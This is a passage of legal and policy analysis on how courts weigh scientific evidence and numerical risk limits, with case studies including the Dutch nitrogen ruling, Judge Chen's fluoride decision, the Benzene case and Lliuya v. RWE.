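A year before the Bonaire ruling, the same district court had an easier starting point in a case about nitrogen pollution, because parliament had already set a number. Nitrogen compounds from Dutch farms, traffic and industry settle on heaths and bogs, where they help common grasses crowd out rarer plants. Ecologists assign each habitat a critical deposition value, the amount of nitrogen it can absorb each year without risk of damage. Dutch law required at least 40 percent of the nitrogen-sensitive area in protected nature sites to be below this value by 2025, and 50 percent by 2030. According to the law firm Houthoff, these are obligations of result, which means the state breaches them if it misses the targets, even if it tried to meet them.

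Greenpeace argued that the state would miss the 2030 target. The government did not claim that its new policies would probably meet it, and it had cut the budget for reducing nitrogen from €25 billion to €5 billion, according to Hausfeld's *Landmark ruling in Greenpeace claim*. In January 2025 the court ordered the state to meet the 50 percent target by December 31, 2030, and to give priority to the most vulnerable habitats. If the state fails, it must pay €10 million (Rechtbank Den Haag's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2025:578* (2025)). The penalty is one two-thousandth of the budget cut, so it gives the government little financial reason to comply.

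The judges stayed close to the statute. They refused Greenpeace's request for 74 percent by 2030, a figure that a government advisory committee had recommended in 2020. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that the court also held that the state had to restore the most threatened habitats as soon as possible, but said it could not name a date. The court therefore used the date parliament had set.

A court will simply enforce a target only if it is set in statute. German farmers had earlier asked a Berlin court to make their government meet its 2020 climate goal, but that goal was only a policy. The court dismissed the case because the government could still protect the farmers' rights adequately by cutting emissions later, according to *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*.

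The Dutch state appealed in April 2025, but the appeal did not suspend the order. The agriculture minister, Wiersma (2025), told parliament to expect a judgment during 2026. The case was still pending on November 4, 2026, when Nieuwe Oogst's *Stikstofaanpak maakt hoger beroep tegen Greenpeace niet sterker* (2026) reported on the government's latest nitrogen plans.

The appeal has raised the technical questions again. The state says it cannot meet the target in time, partly because scientists lowered the critical values in 2023. For example, a heath that receives 12 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each year would move from safe to overloaded if its critical value fell from 15 to 10, even if no farm polluted more. Greenpeace Nederland's *De Natuurzaak in hoger beroep* (2026) replies that the state should have expected the change, because experts review the values every ten years and the state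 helped pay for the research. Greenpeace also cites a study that found farms would have to cut emissions by only 18 percent beyond existing policy if the cuts were concentrated near vulnerable sites. Stichting Stikstofclaim, a foundation that has appealed separately, disputes the models and the critical values themselves. The appeal judges may have to weigh these arguments even though nobody is asking them to invent a target.

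Parliament could also change the number. Greenpeace says two successive cabinets have tried to scrap the statutory targets, but argues that EU law would still require the state to protect the sites. Legislators cannot as easily avoid an order based on a constitution or the European Convention, but they can choose a weak number.

### Judging the number a government chooses

Judges avoid most of the technical work at first when they order a government to choose a number, because they can tell that a statute has no target for 2035 by reading it. They have to do that work when someone claims the new target is too low.

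In 2022 a group of young people asked Germany's Constitutional Court to find the country's amended climate targets inadequate. The court declined to hear the complaint and gave no reasons, but its 2021 order suggests why the complaint had little chance. The judges had considered the science too uncertain to find a 55 percent emissions cut inadequate, so they were unlikely to reject a 65 percent cut. They had also acknowledged that the uncertainty ran in both directions, so the true carbon budget might have been much smaller than 6.7 gigatonnes. By requiring a clear breach, they left the people whom climate change would harm to bear the risk that this estimate was too high.

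South Korea's judges came closer to rejecting a government's figures. The government had compared gross emissions in 2018 with net emissions in 2030, which subtract what forests and other sinks absorb. This makes a cut look larger than it is. Five of the nine judges thought the method unconstitutional, one short of the six votes required. They could see that the two figures measured different things without knowing how much South Korea ought to emit.

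The Bonaire judges also tried to test a target for consistency, with less success. The Dutch aim was to cut emissions to 55 percent below their 1990 level, while governments had agreed at the UN that a 43 percent cut from 2019 levels was necessary worldwide. The judges said it was unclear how the two related and thought they were hard to compare, if only because the Dutch figure left out much of aviation and shipping. For the emissions it does cover, the comparison is fairly simple. Dutch emissions in 2019 were about 18 percent below their 1990 level, so if the country emitted 100 units in 1990, it emitted about 82 in 2019. A 43 percent cut from there leaves about 47 units. A 55 percent cut from 1990 leaves 45, so the Dutch aim is slightly stricter than the worldwide cut.

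The court did not say how much better than the average a rich country should do. It criticized the state more strongly for having less than a 5 percent chance of meeting even its own target with the measures it proposed. A judge can take such a forecast from specialists and compare it with the government's promise, much as the Urgenda judges did.

If parliament now makes 55 percent binding and publishes a carbon budget, Greenpeace could return to court and argue that the budget is too large. The judges would then probably measure it against the decisions of UN climate conferences. The government disputes in its appeal that those decisions bind it, so the Court of Appeal may decide how far Dutch judges can still rely on them.

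## A judge's risk calculation for fluoride in drinking water

In 2024 Edward Chen, a federal judge in San Francisco, worked out for himself how much of a pollutant is too much, which the German and Dutch judges had mostly avoided doing. He found that fluoride in drinking water poses an unreasonable risk to children's intelligence at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level American towns aim for. He could do this because a statute required him to decide the question without deferring to the EPA. In May 2026 an appeals court threw out his order because of how he had gathered evidence, and did not examine his toxicology.

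### Why Chen owed the agency no deference

Water suppliers add fluoride to the drinking water of about 200 million Americans to prevent tooth decay. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Congress strengthened in 2016, the EPA must regulate any chemical use that presents an "unreasonable risk". Anyone may petition the agency to start writing a rule. If it refuses, the petitioner can sue, and the judge considers the risk *de novo*, as if the agency had never decided.

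The petitioner has to prove an unreasonable risk by a preponderance of the evidence. The judge may not consider costs or other "nonrisk factors", so he could not weigh fluoride's benefits for teeth.

One practical reason to treat refusals this way is that they may leave a judge with little to review, whereas an agency that makes a rule compiles a long record, like the 10,000 pages in the leaded gasoline case. But the provision also lets a single trial judge overrule the agency's specialists on a scientific question. Borst (2024), in *Fluoride ruling pushes EPA for regulatory action*, called the fluoride ruling a rare instance of a judge doing so.

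The advocacy group Food & Water Watch and others petitioned the EPA in November 2016, and the agency denied the petition three months later. The EPA then argued in court that the plaintiffs had to supply everything the Act requires in the agency's own risk evaluations. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Court Orders EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water under TSCA*, Chen rejected this argument in 2019 but thought those requirements could serve as guidance.

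### Two trials and 72 studies

Chen held a seven-day trial in June 2020. He then put the case on hold, partly because the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal research body, was about to publish a review of fluoride and children's development. He resumed the case in October 2022 and held a second, ten-day trial in early 2024. He issued his 80-page decision as *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

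The NTP had assessed 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ. It rated 19 as high quality, and 18 of those linked higher fluoride exposure to lower IQ. It concluded with moderate confidence that the link exists at about 1.5 milligrams per litre and above, which is twice the American level. It said more research was needed on lower exposures.

The best evidence on lower exposures came from birth cohorts, in which researchers measure fluoride in women's urine during pregnancy and later test their children. The results conflicted:

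- In Mexico City, an extra 0.5 milligrams per litre in the mother's urine went with an IQ 2.5 points lower.
- In six Canadian cities, an extra 1 milligram per litre went with an IQ about 4.5 points lower in boys, but the study found no significant link in girls.
- In Odense, Denmark, 837 pairs of mothers and children showed no significant link.
- In the Basque Country of Spain, an extra 1 milligram per litre went with an IQ 15 points *higher* in boys.

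Chen gave the Spanish study little weight. The EPA's own epidemiologist, David Savitz, doubted that fluoride could raise IQ by that much, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers left out a routine adjustment for diluted urine. The study also did not directly account for seafood, which contains both fluoride and fatty acids that help the brain. Chen thought the Danish result was compatible with the North American ones because a small effect is hard to detect when everyone's exposure is low. That is true, but it also means that a low-exposure study that found no effect could hardly have counted against the plaintiffs.

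The experts disagreed less than the length of the trials suggests. Stanley Barone, an EPA scientist, accepted that there was moderate evidence of a link at some level above 1.5, and said there was more data at 4 and above. Savitz had no reason to challenge the NTP's conclusion about higher exposures, and both men were mainly concerned with lower ones. Philippe Grandjean testified for the plaintiffs about his own published estimates of the harmful dose, which Chen then used. Grandjean was not a neutral source, but the EPA had cited his earlier work as a model of how to make such estimates.

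### From 4 milligrams to 0.04

Chen followed the EPA's usual method. The assessor first picks a starting level, a dose at which the evidence shows harm or a statistical model predicts it. The assessor then divides this level by a safety factor, which allows for possible gaps in the data, to get a tolerable level. A risk is present if people's actual exposure is higher than that.

Chen chose 4 milligrams per litre as a cautious starting level because he wanted a figure that favoured the EPA. He said 1.5 would also have been reasonable. The EPA normally divides the starting level by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. It generally divides by a second factor when the starting level is the lowest dose with an observed effect, since a smaller dose might also do harm. Chen used 10 for the second factor too. Dividing 4 by both factors gives a tolerable level of 0.04 milligrams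 per litre. American tap water, at 0.7, has more than 17 times as much.

Chen also ran the calculation with fluoride in pregnant women's urine, where the median in fluoridated communities was 0.8 milligrams per litre. Grandjean had estimated that 0.28 was enough to lower a child's IQ by one point. The EPA objected that Grandjean had assumed a straight-line relation between dose and harm. Assuming a curved relation raised the estimate to 0.768, but that analysis left out the Danish data. Chen doubled the figure to 1.536 to allow for the missing data and still found a risk.

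The table shows how the answer changes. Chen did not calculate the rows that start from 1.5 or use a factor of 3.

| Measured in | Starting level (mg/L) | Safety factor | Tolerable level (mg/L) | Actual exposure (mg/L) | Risk present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Water | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Water | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.7 | No |
| Water | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.7 | Yes |
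| Urine | 0.28 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Urine | 1.536 | 10 | 0.154 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Urine | 1.536 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.8 | Yes |

If the starting level is 4, the finding holds for any factor above about 5.7. If the factor is 10, it holds for any starting level below 7. So if one accepts the EPA's customary factors, Chen was right that the experts' dispute over the exact harmful dose did not matter much.

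The judgment about acceptable risk lies in choosing those factors. A factor of 10 is conventional, but toxicologists sometimes use a smaller one when their data already come from the most sensitive people, as the EPA did for nitrate in infants' drinking water. Unborn and young children are arguably such a group for fluoride. With no safety factor at all, water at 0.7 would pass whether the starting level was 4 or 1.5, though the median pregnant woman would still exceed Grandjean's 0.28. Chen took the factor of 10 from the defendant, so he did not have to defend it on its merits.

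This also answers part of the main scientific criticism. *Decision in EPA Case*, from the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, points out that the National Academies, which reviewed drafts of the NTP report, had warned against using it to draw conclusions about the low levels typical of fluoridated water. But Chen needed only a harmful level and a rule for how far below it people should stay, not proof of harm at 0.7. He acknowledged that his finding "does not conclude with certainty" that fluoridated water injures anyone.

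### Statistical slips

Chen handled most of the evidence carefully, but he made at least two mistakes that a statistician would probably have caught. Grandjean's best estimate of the dose that lowers IQ by one point was 0.45 milligrams per litre. The 0.28 figure was the lower end of the margin of error, which the EPA's method uses as a cautious starting level. Chen treated 0.28 as the best estimate when he calculated the likely harm. He divided typical and high exposures by it and got losses of 2.9 to 6.8 IQ points. Dividing by 0.45 would have given 1.8 to 4.2 points.

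He also gave the average urinary fluoride of the Canadian mothers as 0.42 milligrams per litre in fluoridated areas and 0.27 elsewhere. In the published study, those figures are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the women's levels varied. The averages were 0.69 and 0.40. Another part of his opinion gave the median for fluoridated areas in the same group of women as 0.77, which suggested that 0.42 was not the average.

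Neither error changes the result. A loss of two IQ points is still serious across a population, and Chen used the correct exposure figures in his main calculation. But the errors support Judge Bazelon's worry, in the leaded gasoline case, about judges who read scientific studies without training. They also support Bazelon's remedy, because Chen showed his working in enough detail for others to find them.

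### An order without a limit

After finding a risk, Chen had to decide whether it was unreasonable. He considered the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed, their vulnerability, and the strength of the evidence. About two million pregnant women and 300,000 babies fed only formula were exposed, while the EPA had called other risks unreasonable when they affected fewer than 500 people. He thought the uncertainties in the data were roughly neutral.

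Chen then ordered the EPA to start making a rule. The Act let the agency choose a response, from a warning label to a ban, and the plaintiffs had not asked Chen to pick one. He wrote that the agency could not ignore the risk.

Chen's calculation would have made a poor limit anyway. He estimated that fluoridated water accounts for about half of the fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine. If a town stopped adding fluoride, the median urinary level would fall from 0.8 to about 0.4 milligrams per litre, because women would still get fluoride from tea, toothpaste and food. That is 14 times the tolerable level based on Grandjean's 0.28, and more than twice the one based on 1.536. The method can show that exposure is too close to a harmful dose without identifying a level that a water company could achieve. Choosing a limit would also mean weighing IQ against tooth decay, which Chen could not do in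 his finding under the Act.

### The Ninth Circuit's objection

The Biden administration appealed in January 2025, and the Trump administration continued the appeal. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the EPA raised legal objections and did not ask the appeals court to review the scientific findings. Mondaq's *Trump EPA seeks reversal of ruling that typical levels of drinking water* describes two of the objections. The agency said the plaintiffs' right to sue depended on one member of Food & Water Watch, and that a ban on adding fluoride would not help her because her water contains it naturally. It also said Chen should have considered only the evidence in the original petition.

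A third objection succeeded in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), where three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Chen had "commandeered" the case. American courts rely on the parties to choose the issues and supply the facts. The two sides had agreed not to use the NTP review at the first trial, and later both asked Chen to decide on the evidence he had already heard, but he insisted on seeing the review. The appeals court vacated his order and told him to rule again using only the record of the first trial.

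The rule has a sensible purpose, since a judge who decides which evidence is missing may end up building one side's case. It also helped the EPA, which had argued after the first trial that the plaintiffs should lose because they had no systematic review of the research. But the result is odd for a question about present danger, because Chen must now "travel back in time to August 2020", as the plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, put it in E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*.

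The decision sets no precedent, but other judges may follow its reasoning. The Supreme Court sent a chemist to Ducktown and the Trail tribunal waited more than two years for measurements. A judge who wants to do something similar would be safer getting the parties' agreement or using the formal rules for appointing experts.

In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the U.S. Supreme Court to extend their deadline for seeking review to October 19. Connett and Reeves (2026), in *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari*, explained that the plaintiffs were also waiting for the Ninth Circuit to clarify what Chen could consider about their right to sue. The EPA announced in April 2025 that it would review the science on fluoride again under a different statute, but with Chen's order vacated, no court order requires it to write a rule.

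### One in a thousand or one in a billion

Under ordinary review, Chen would probably have had to uphold the EPA's refusal, because a rational official could have relied on the NTP's own doubts about low exposures. In that kind of review, a court evaluates the agency's reasons and can reject a number because they are inadequate, even if the number might be right.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene in workplace air. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority,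 said OSHA first had to show that workers faced a "significant" risk at the existing limit.

Stevens gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene will be fatal. He left the agency to decide where between these a risk becomes significant, and said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

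The first figure is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from repeated exposure, so the millionfold gap between them overstates the difference in risk. Someone who takes five drinks a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about one in 7,800, or roughly an eighth of one in a thousand. If 200 million people drank that much, one would die every day on average. Stevens was illustrating a point and had no need to be exact, but OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a working life as its benchmark for a significant risk.

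OSHA then estimated leukaemia deaths at different exposures and reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The ruling improved the agency's reasoning but left the old limit in place for seven more years. Unlike OSHA's estimates, Chen's method can show that exposure is 17 times the tolerable level but not how likely a child is to be harmed.

### Nuclear waste and the limits of deference

Three years later the Supreme Court reviewed a number about nuclear waste much more leniently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived waste from power plants would release no radiation once it was sealed underground. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Bazelon, held that this assumption hid the uncertainty from the officials who decided on licences.

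In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". She accepted the Commission's figure of zero partly because the Commission had discussed the uncertainties openly, was using the figure for a limited purpose, and had offset it with a pessimistic assumption that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before sealing.

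O'Connor's principle is easier to defend for the prediction about leaks than for the decision to record the risk as zero. Geologists know more than judges about whether salt beds leak, but how to present a small, uncertain risk to people deciding on a licence is partly a policy choice. O'Connor upheld that choice as reasonable.

Courts that defer to an agency on science can still reject a number that conflicts with a statute. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to set radiation standards for a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, that were "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported that the greatest exposures might be tens or hundreds of thousands of years away, and that scientists could assess the site's performance for about a million years. It found no scientific basis for ending the standard at 10,000 years. The EPA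 ended it there anyway, citing its policy for other sites and the difficulty of regulating further ahead.

The D.C. Circuit struck down that cut-off in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The judges compared the agency's rule with the Academy's report and found them inconsistent, which did not require knowing how fast waste canisters corrode. They left the EPA to choose a replacement or ask Congress to change the law. In 2008 the agency kept its limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added one of 100 millirem a year for the period up to a million years.

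Judges are probably best at this kind of technical review. It worked because Congress had named an expert body and made its advice binding. Without that requirement, a court following *Baltimore Gas* might well have accepted 10,000 years as a reasonable cutoff.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under the 1984 precedent *Chevron*, courts also deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to the agency's view.

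Under Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion, courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, so *Baltimore Gas* remains good law. When Congress has given an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set an "appropriate" limit, courts still check only that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly.

If the EPA set a fluoride limit, a court would decide for itself what "unreasonable risk" means but would still defer to the agency on how fluoride affects IQ. The line between legal and scientific questions is not always clear. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs. Judges must now answer that question because it concerns the meaning of a statute, but few could do so without a biochemist's help.

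Under ordinary review, courts can still either uphold or overturn EPA rules. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's tighter national limits on soot, even though the Trump administration had asked it to strike them down. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that on September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, along with the finding of risk behind it. Chen had cited the EPA's work on that chemical, in which one starting level came from a single study of mouse pups, to show how little evidence the agency itself sometimes relied on.

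## Expert roles, evidence rules and studies of how judges handle numbers

Courts have more conventional ways of bringing in technical knowledge than the one Judge Chen used in the fluoride case, and each has its own rules and weaknesses. Researchers have also tested how well judges understand scientific evidence and how easily an irrelevant number influences the figure they choose.

### Screening the parties' experts

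In American courts, most technical knowledge comes from experts whom the parties choose and pay. A company can interview ten specialists and call the one whose estimate helps it most. If its opponent does the same, the judge hears two figures from opposite ends of scientific opinion and little about the middle.

Federal judges must screen this testimony. Under an older test, known as *Frye*, a judge asked only whether specialists generally accepted the expert's method. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) replaced that test in federal courts. The change gave judges the job of "separating good science from bad", according to *Admitting Doubt* (2010), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*. The Supreme Court suggested four questions:

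- Can anyone test the theory, and so show it to be false if it is?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- How often does the method give wrong answers, and do any standards control its use?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

Chief Justice William Rehnquist disagreed with this part of the ruling. He wrote that he did not know what "falsifiability" meant here and suspected that some trial judges would not know either. He did not think the rules required them to become "amateur scientists".

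Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert to have enough facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Some judges had been leaving doubts about these points to the jury, but a December 2023 amendment made clear that the party calling the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, by Jurs, reviews earlier research which found that litigants challenged opposing experts more often after *Daubert*, apparently because judges had tightened their standards.

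Screening experts under *Daubert* helps less when judges set safety limits. Judges usually decide whether to grant an injunction without a jury, and appeal courts let them apply *Daubert* more loosely when there is no jury to mislead. Screening can exclude an expert who used a bad method, but it may not help the judge choose between two who used good ones. For example, both engineers who testified about how long TVA would need to build a scrubber could probably have passed.

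Koehler (2018) calls *Daubert*'s guidance "sensible, but vague" and asks how a trial judge can know whether an error rate is comfortably low. Sometimes common sense is enough. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. Laboratories can measure a forensic test's error rate by giving examiners samples whose origin the laboratory already knows. Nobody can check a forecast of a rare disaster that way, so the judge has to examine the assumptions behind it.

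### Experts who answer to the court

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge may appoint an expert even if neither side has asked for one. The expert must tell both sides about any findings, and either side can cross-examine the expert. Judge Lord's experts in the Lake Superior case had a similar role.

Few judges appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the U.S. federal courts, surveyed 431 federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993). Only 20 percent had ever appointed an expert, about half of them just once. Most judges thought such experts could help, but they seldom saw a case that needed one, were reluctant to interfere with the parties' presentation, or recognised the need too late. In almost every case with an appointed expert, the outcome matched that expert's advice, so choosing the expert may largely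 settle the technical dispute.

A panel spreads that influence over several people. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of claims that silicone breast implants caused immune disorders, appointed four scientists from different fields. They took about two years to report that the evidence did not support the link. Appointing them was a good use of the rule because the claims depended on the same factual question. A panel asked to set a safe limit would also have to know how much risk the law allows.

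A special master can give the evidence more time than a busy trial judge has, but a judge cannot hand over a case simply because it is difficult. In 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson referred a dispute over Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows to the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master. The D.C. Circuit revoked the appointment the next year, holding that technical complexity did not justify delegating the judge's role.

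The U.S. Supreme Court relies on masters when states sue each other, so it no longer has to decide such cases on affidavits, as it did in the 1907 Ducktown case. Florida, for example, asked the Court to cap Georgia's use of water from a shared river basin. Two masters in turn examined the evidence, and in 2021 the justices unanimously refused because Florida had not proved that Georgia's use had seriously harmed it.

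Technical assessors advise a judge during a case instead of testifying. In ship collision cases, English judges can sit with experienced mariners, who advise on what a competent crew would have done. This is quick and cheap, but the parties cannot cross-examine an assessor, so mistakes are harder to catch.

Sweden's land and environment courts include technically trained judges, who vote alongside the legally trained judges. These courts have long issued permits for large industrial plants, often with numerical emission limits, which shows that setting such limits can be routine work for a court. But they apply a detailed environmental code and hear from specialist agencies, while an American judge in a nuisance case may have neither.

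In *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier suggests reviving juries of specialists, like the cooks and fishmongers who tried a seller of bad food in 1394. Such juries might improve verdicts on damages, but they would do little for injunctions, which judges normally decide themselves.

### *Lliuya v. RWE*: a flood risk of one percent

In Germany, as in much of continental Europe, the judge usually appoints the main expert. Private experts mostly support the argument of the party that hired them, though their criticisms can require the court to investigate further.

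Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns part of a house in Huaraz, Peru, about 25 kilometres below the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake burst its natural dam, and the flood killed several thousand people. Lliuya sued the energy company RWE in 2015, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glacier above the lake. He wanted RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his house, in proportion to its share of global emissions, which he eventually put at 0.38 percent. Under German law, he had to show that a flood was a concrete threat to his property.

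The appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), first had to decide how far ahead to look, and it chose 30 years. An avalanche, an earthquake or building work had transformed the lake every few decades, so the judges thought nobody could seriously predict its condition for longer than that. They rejected a shorter period because a flood could destroy the house. German water law uses the once-in-a-century flood as its standard, but the judges did not apply it because it governs public planning rather than claims between private parties.

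The court appointed Rolf Katzenbach, a geotechnical engineer, and Johannes Hübl, a specialist in alpine hazards. They visited the lake in May 2022, surveyed it by drone and simulated blocks of ice falling into it. The judges had asked whether a flood was "sufficiently" probable without giving a figure. The experts took this to mean a chance of more than 50 percent within 30 years, so they studied an event expected about once in 45 years. They found that the resulting flood would not reach the house. But by choosing 50 percent, they had in effect decided how much risk the law tolerates, which was the judges' job. In April 2024 the judges asked a better question: how likely was a flood at the house?

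The experts found that water would reach the house only if at least 1.4 million cubic metres of ice fell into the lake and raised a wave at least 20 metres high. They fitted a statistical curve to five events recorded at the lake between 2003 and 2024, and estimated that such a wave would occur about once in 3,000 years. The chance of at least one such wave in 30 years is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/3,000)^30, or about 1 percent. If one did occur, the water would be at most 20 centimetres deep at the house and would not endanger the structure.

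### How Lliuya's experts disagreed

Lliuya's experts objected that this estimate left out large rockfalls and assumed the future would resemble the past two decades. Warming thaws permafrost, the frozen ground that helps hold steep slopes together. The glaciologist Wilfried Haeberli calculated the chance of a large rockfall from records in the Alps, then multiplied it by a "climate factor" of 2 to 4. BGC Engineering, a Canadian firm, used a list of rockfalls in the surrounding national park to calculate a chance of about 0.05 percent over 30 years, then raised the yearly rate a hundredfold to allow for local conditions and thawing.

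| Estimate | Event | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Court's experts | Flood reaches the house | About 1% |
| Court's experts, with a climate factor of 2 to 4 | Flood reaches the house | 2 to 4% |
| BGC | Rockfall of over 1 million cubic metres | 4.7% |
| Haeberli | Rockfall of over 1 million cubic metres | 21 to 38% |
| Haeberli's method, as corrected by the court's experts | Rockfall of over 1 million cubic metres | 5.6% |

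A rockfall of that size would not necessarily send water as far as the house, so the last three figures overstate the risk to the house. The court's experts also faulted how Lliuya's side had reached them. Haeberli had counted 56 rockfalls in the Alps, but only seven happened near glaciers or permafrost. BGC had no local evidence to justify multiplying by 100. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), Lliuya's expert thought the climate factor raised the chance of a flood wave to 10 or even 20 percent.

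The judges accepted the figure of 1 percent and dismissed the claim in May 2025. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) explains that they preferred an analysis of the particular lake to general statistics. They also used a standard proposed by Lliuya's own experts, that the law should cover any event with a chance of about 10 percent in 30 years, or once in 300 years. Lliuya could have met that standard only if the risk were about ten times the court's estimate, and a climate factor of 4 was not nearly enough.

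This makes the result look safe, but five events in about two decades are little evidence for estimating the frequency of a wave expected once in 3,000 years. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve far beyond the data. The experts made several cautious assumptions, such as ignoring a stretch of shallow water that would cut the overflow by about a fifth. But these mostly concern how far a wave would travel, not how often a large mass of ice or rock will fall.

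In Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025), Paul Grimm and Jan-Erik Schirmer criticise the experts for excluding rockfalls and projecting past data forward, although the IPCC expects such events to become more likely. If local permafrost data were missing, they argue, the court should have had someone collect them. The experts had planned to drill boreholes, but Peruvian authorities had not given permission and the cost was too high. The experts also said that a few boreholes would not have supplied the long-term data they needed. The missing data counted against Lliuya because he had the burden of proof, whereas the court at Ducktown had held missing records against the company that kept them.

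Lliuya also challenged the competence and neutrality of the appointed experts. He complained that neither man was a glacier specialist. He later asked the court to remove Katzenbach for bias, which delayed the judgment by about six weeks, according to the Wuppertal Institute's *A Historic Verdict for Global Climate Justice* (2025).

The judges never said what probability would have been enough. Lliuya cited a 1988 case in which Germany's highest civil court held a drinks company responsible for an exploding lemonade bottle, although the risk was below 0.1 percent. The Hamm judges replied that a tiny risk adds up when a factory keeps producing bottles. Even one explosion per 100,000 bottles would mean ten for every million sold.

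That distinction is sound, but it also shows how a private lawsuit narrows the question. The court assessed the danger to one house in Huaraz, a city of about 50,000 people. Grimm and Schirmer suggest that a neighbour closer to the river might have faced a much higher risk. An official deciding whether to lower the lake would consider the whole city. The court did agree with Lliuya on the law, holding that large emitters can in principle be liable for such risks.

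### The dispute over the judges' science manual

American judges who want neutral background can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center produces with the National Academies. The fourth edition, published in December 2025, added chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science, according to the Eos article *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges* (2026).

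Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general demanded on January 29, 2026, that the Center withdraw the climate chapter. Eight days later the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, told them in a one-sentence letter that it had done so, Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports. Wentz and Horton, who wrote the chapter, say in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"* (2026) that 22 of the attorneys general also urged Congress to investigate the Center and perhaps cut off its funding.

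The National Academies kept the climate science chapter on their own website until August. Mogensen (2026) reports in *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* that they then took it down during an independent review of how the authors and editors had produced it. The Academies said they were not questioning the validity of climate science. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that President Trump had by then threatened the Academies' funding over the material.

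The attorneys general complained that both authors were affiliated with Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law and had consulted no one who disagreed with them. A forensic accountant argued in National Law Review's *Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* that the chapter would not meet the standards judges apply to expert witnesses. The affiliation is a reasonable concern, because judges treat the manual as neutral. But scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter, and the editors could have answered the complaint by adding another author or revising the text. Removing the chapter leaves judges more dependent on "adversarially hired and paid witnesses", as 28 of the manual's co-authors wrote in an open letter quoted in Earth.org's *Political Attack*.

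Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos that she had used the manual "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me". Using it this way helps a judge notice what both sides have left out, but it also comes close to what the Ninth Circuit criticised in the fluoride case. Reading about how epidemiology works is safer than looking up the answer to the disputed question, though a good chapter on a narrow subject may explain the methods and also give the answer.

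### Testing what judges understand

In *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 400 American state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Most judges called the criteria useful, but when interviewers asked how they would apply them, only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4 percent showed a clear understanding of error rates. The judges did far better on peer review and general acceptance, which they can check without knowing statistics.

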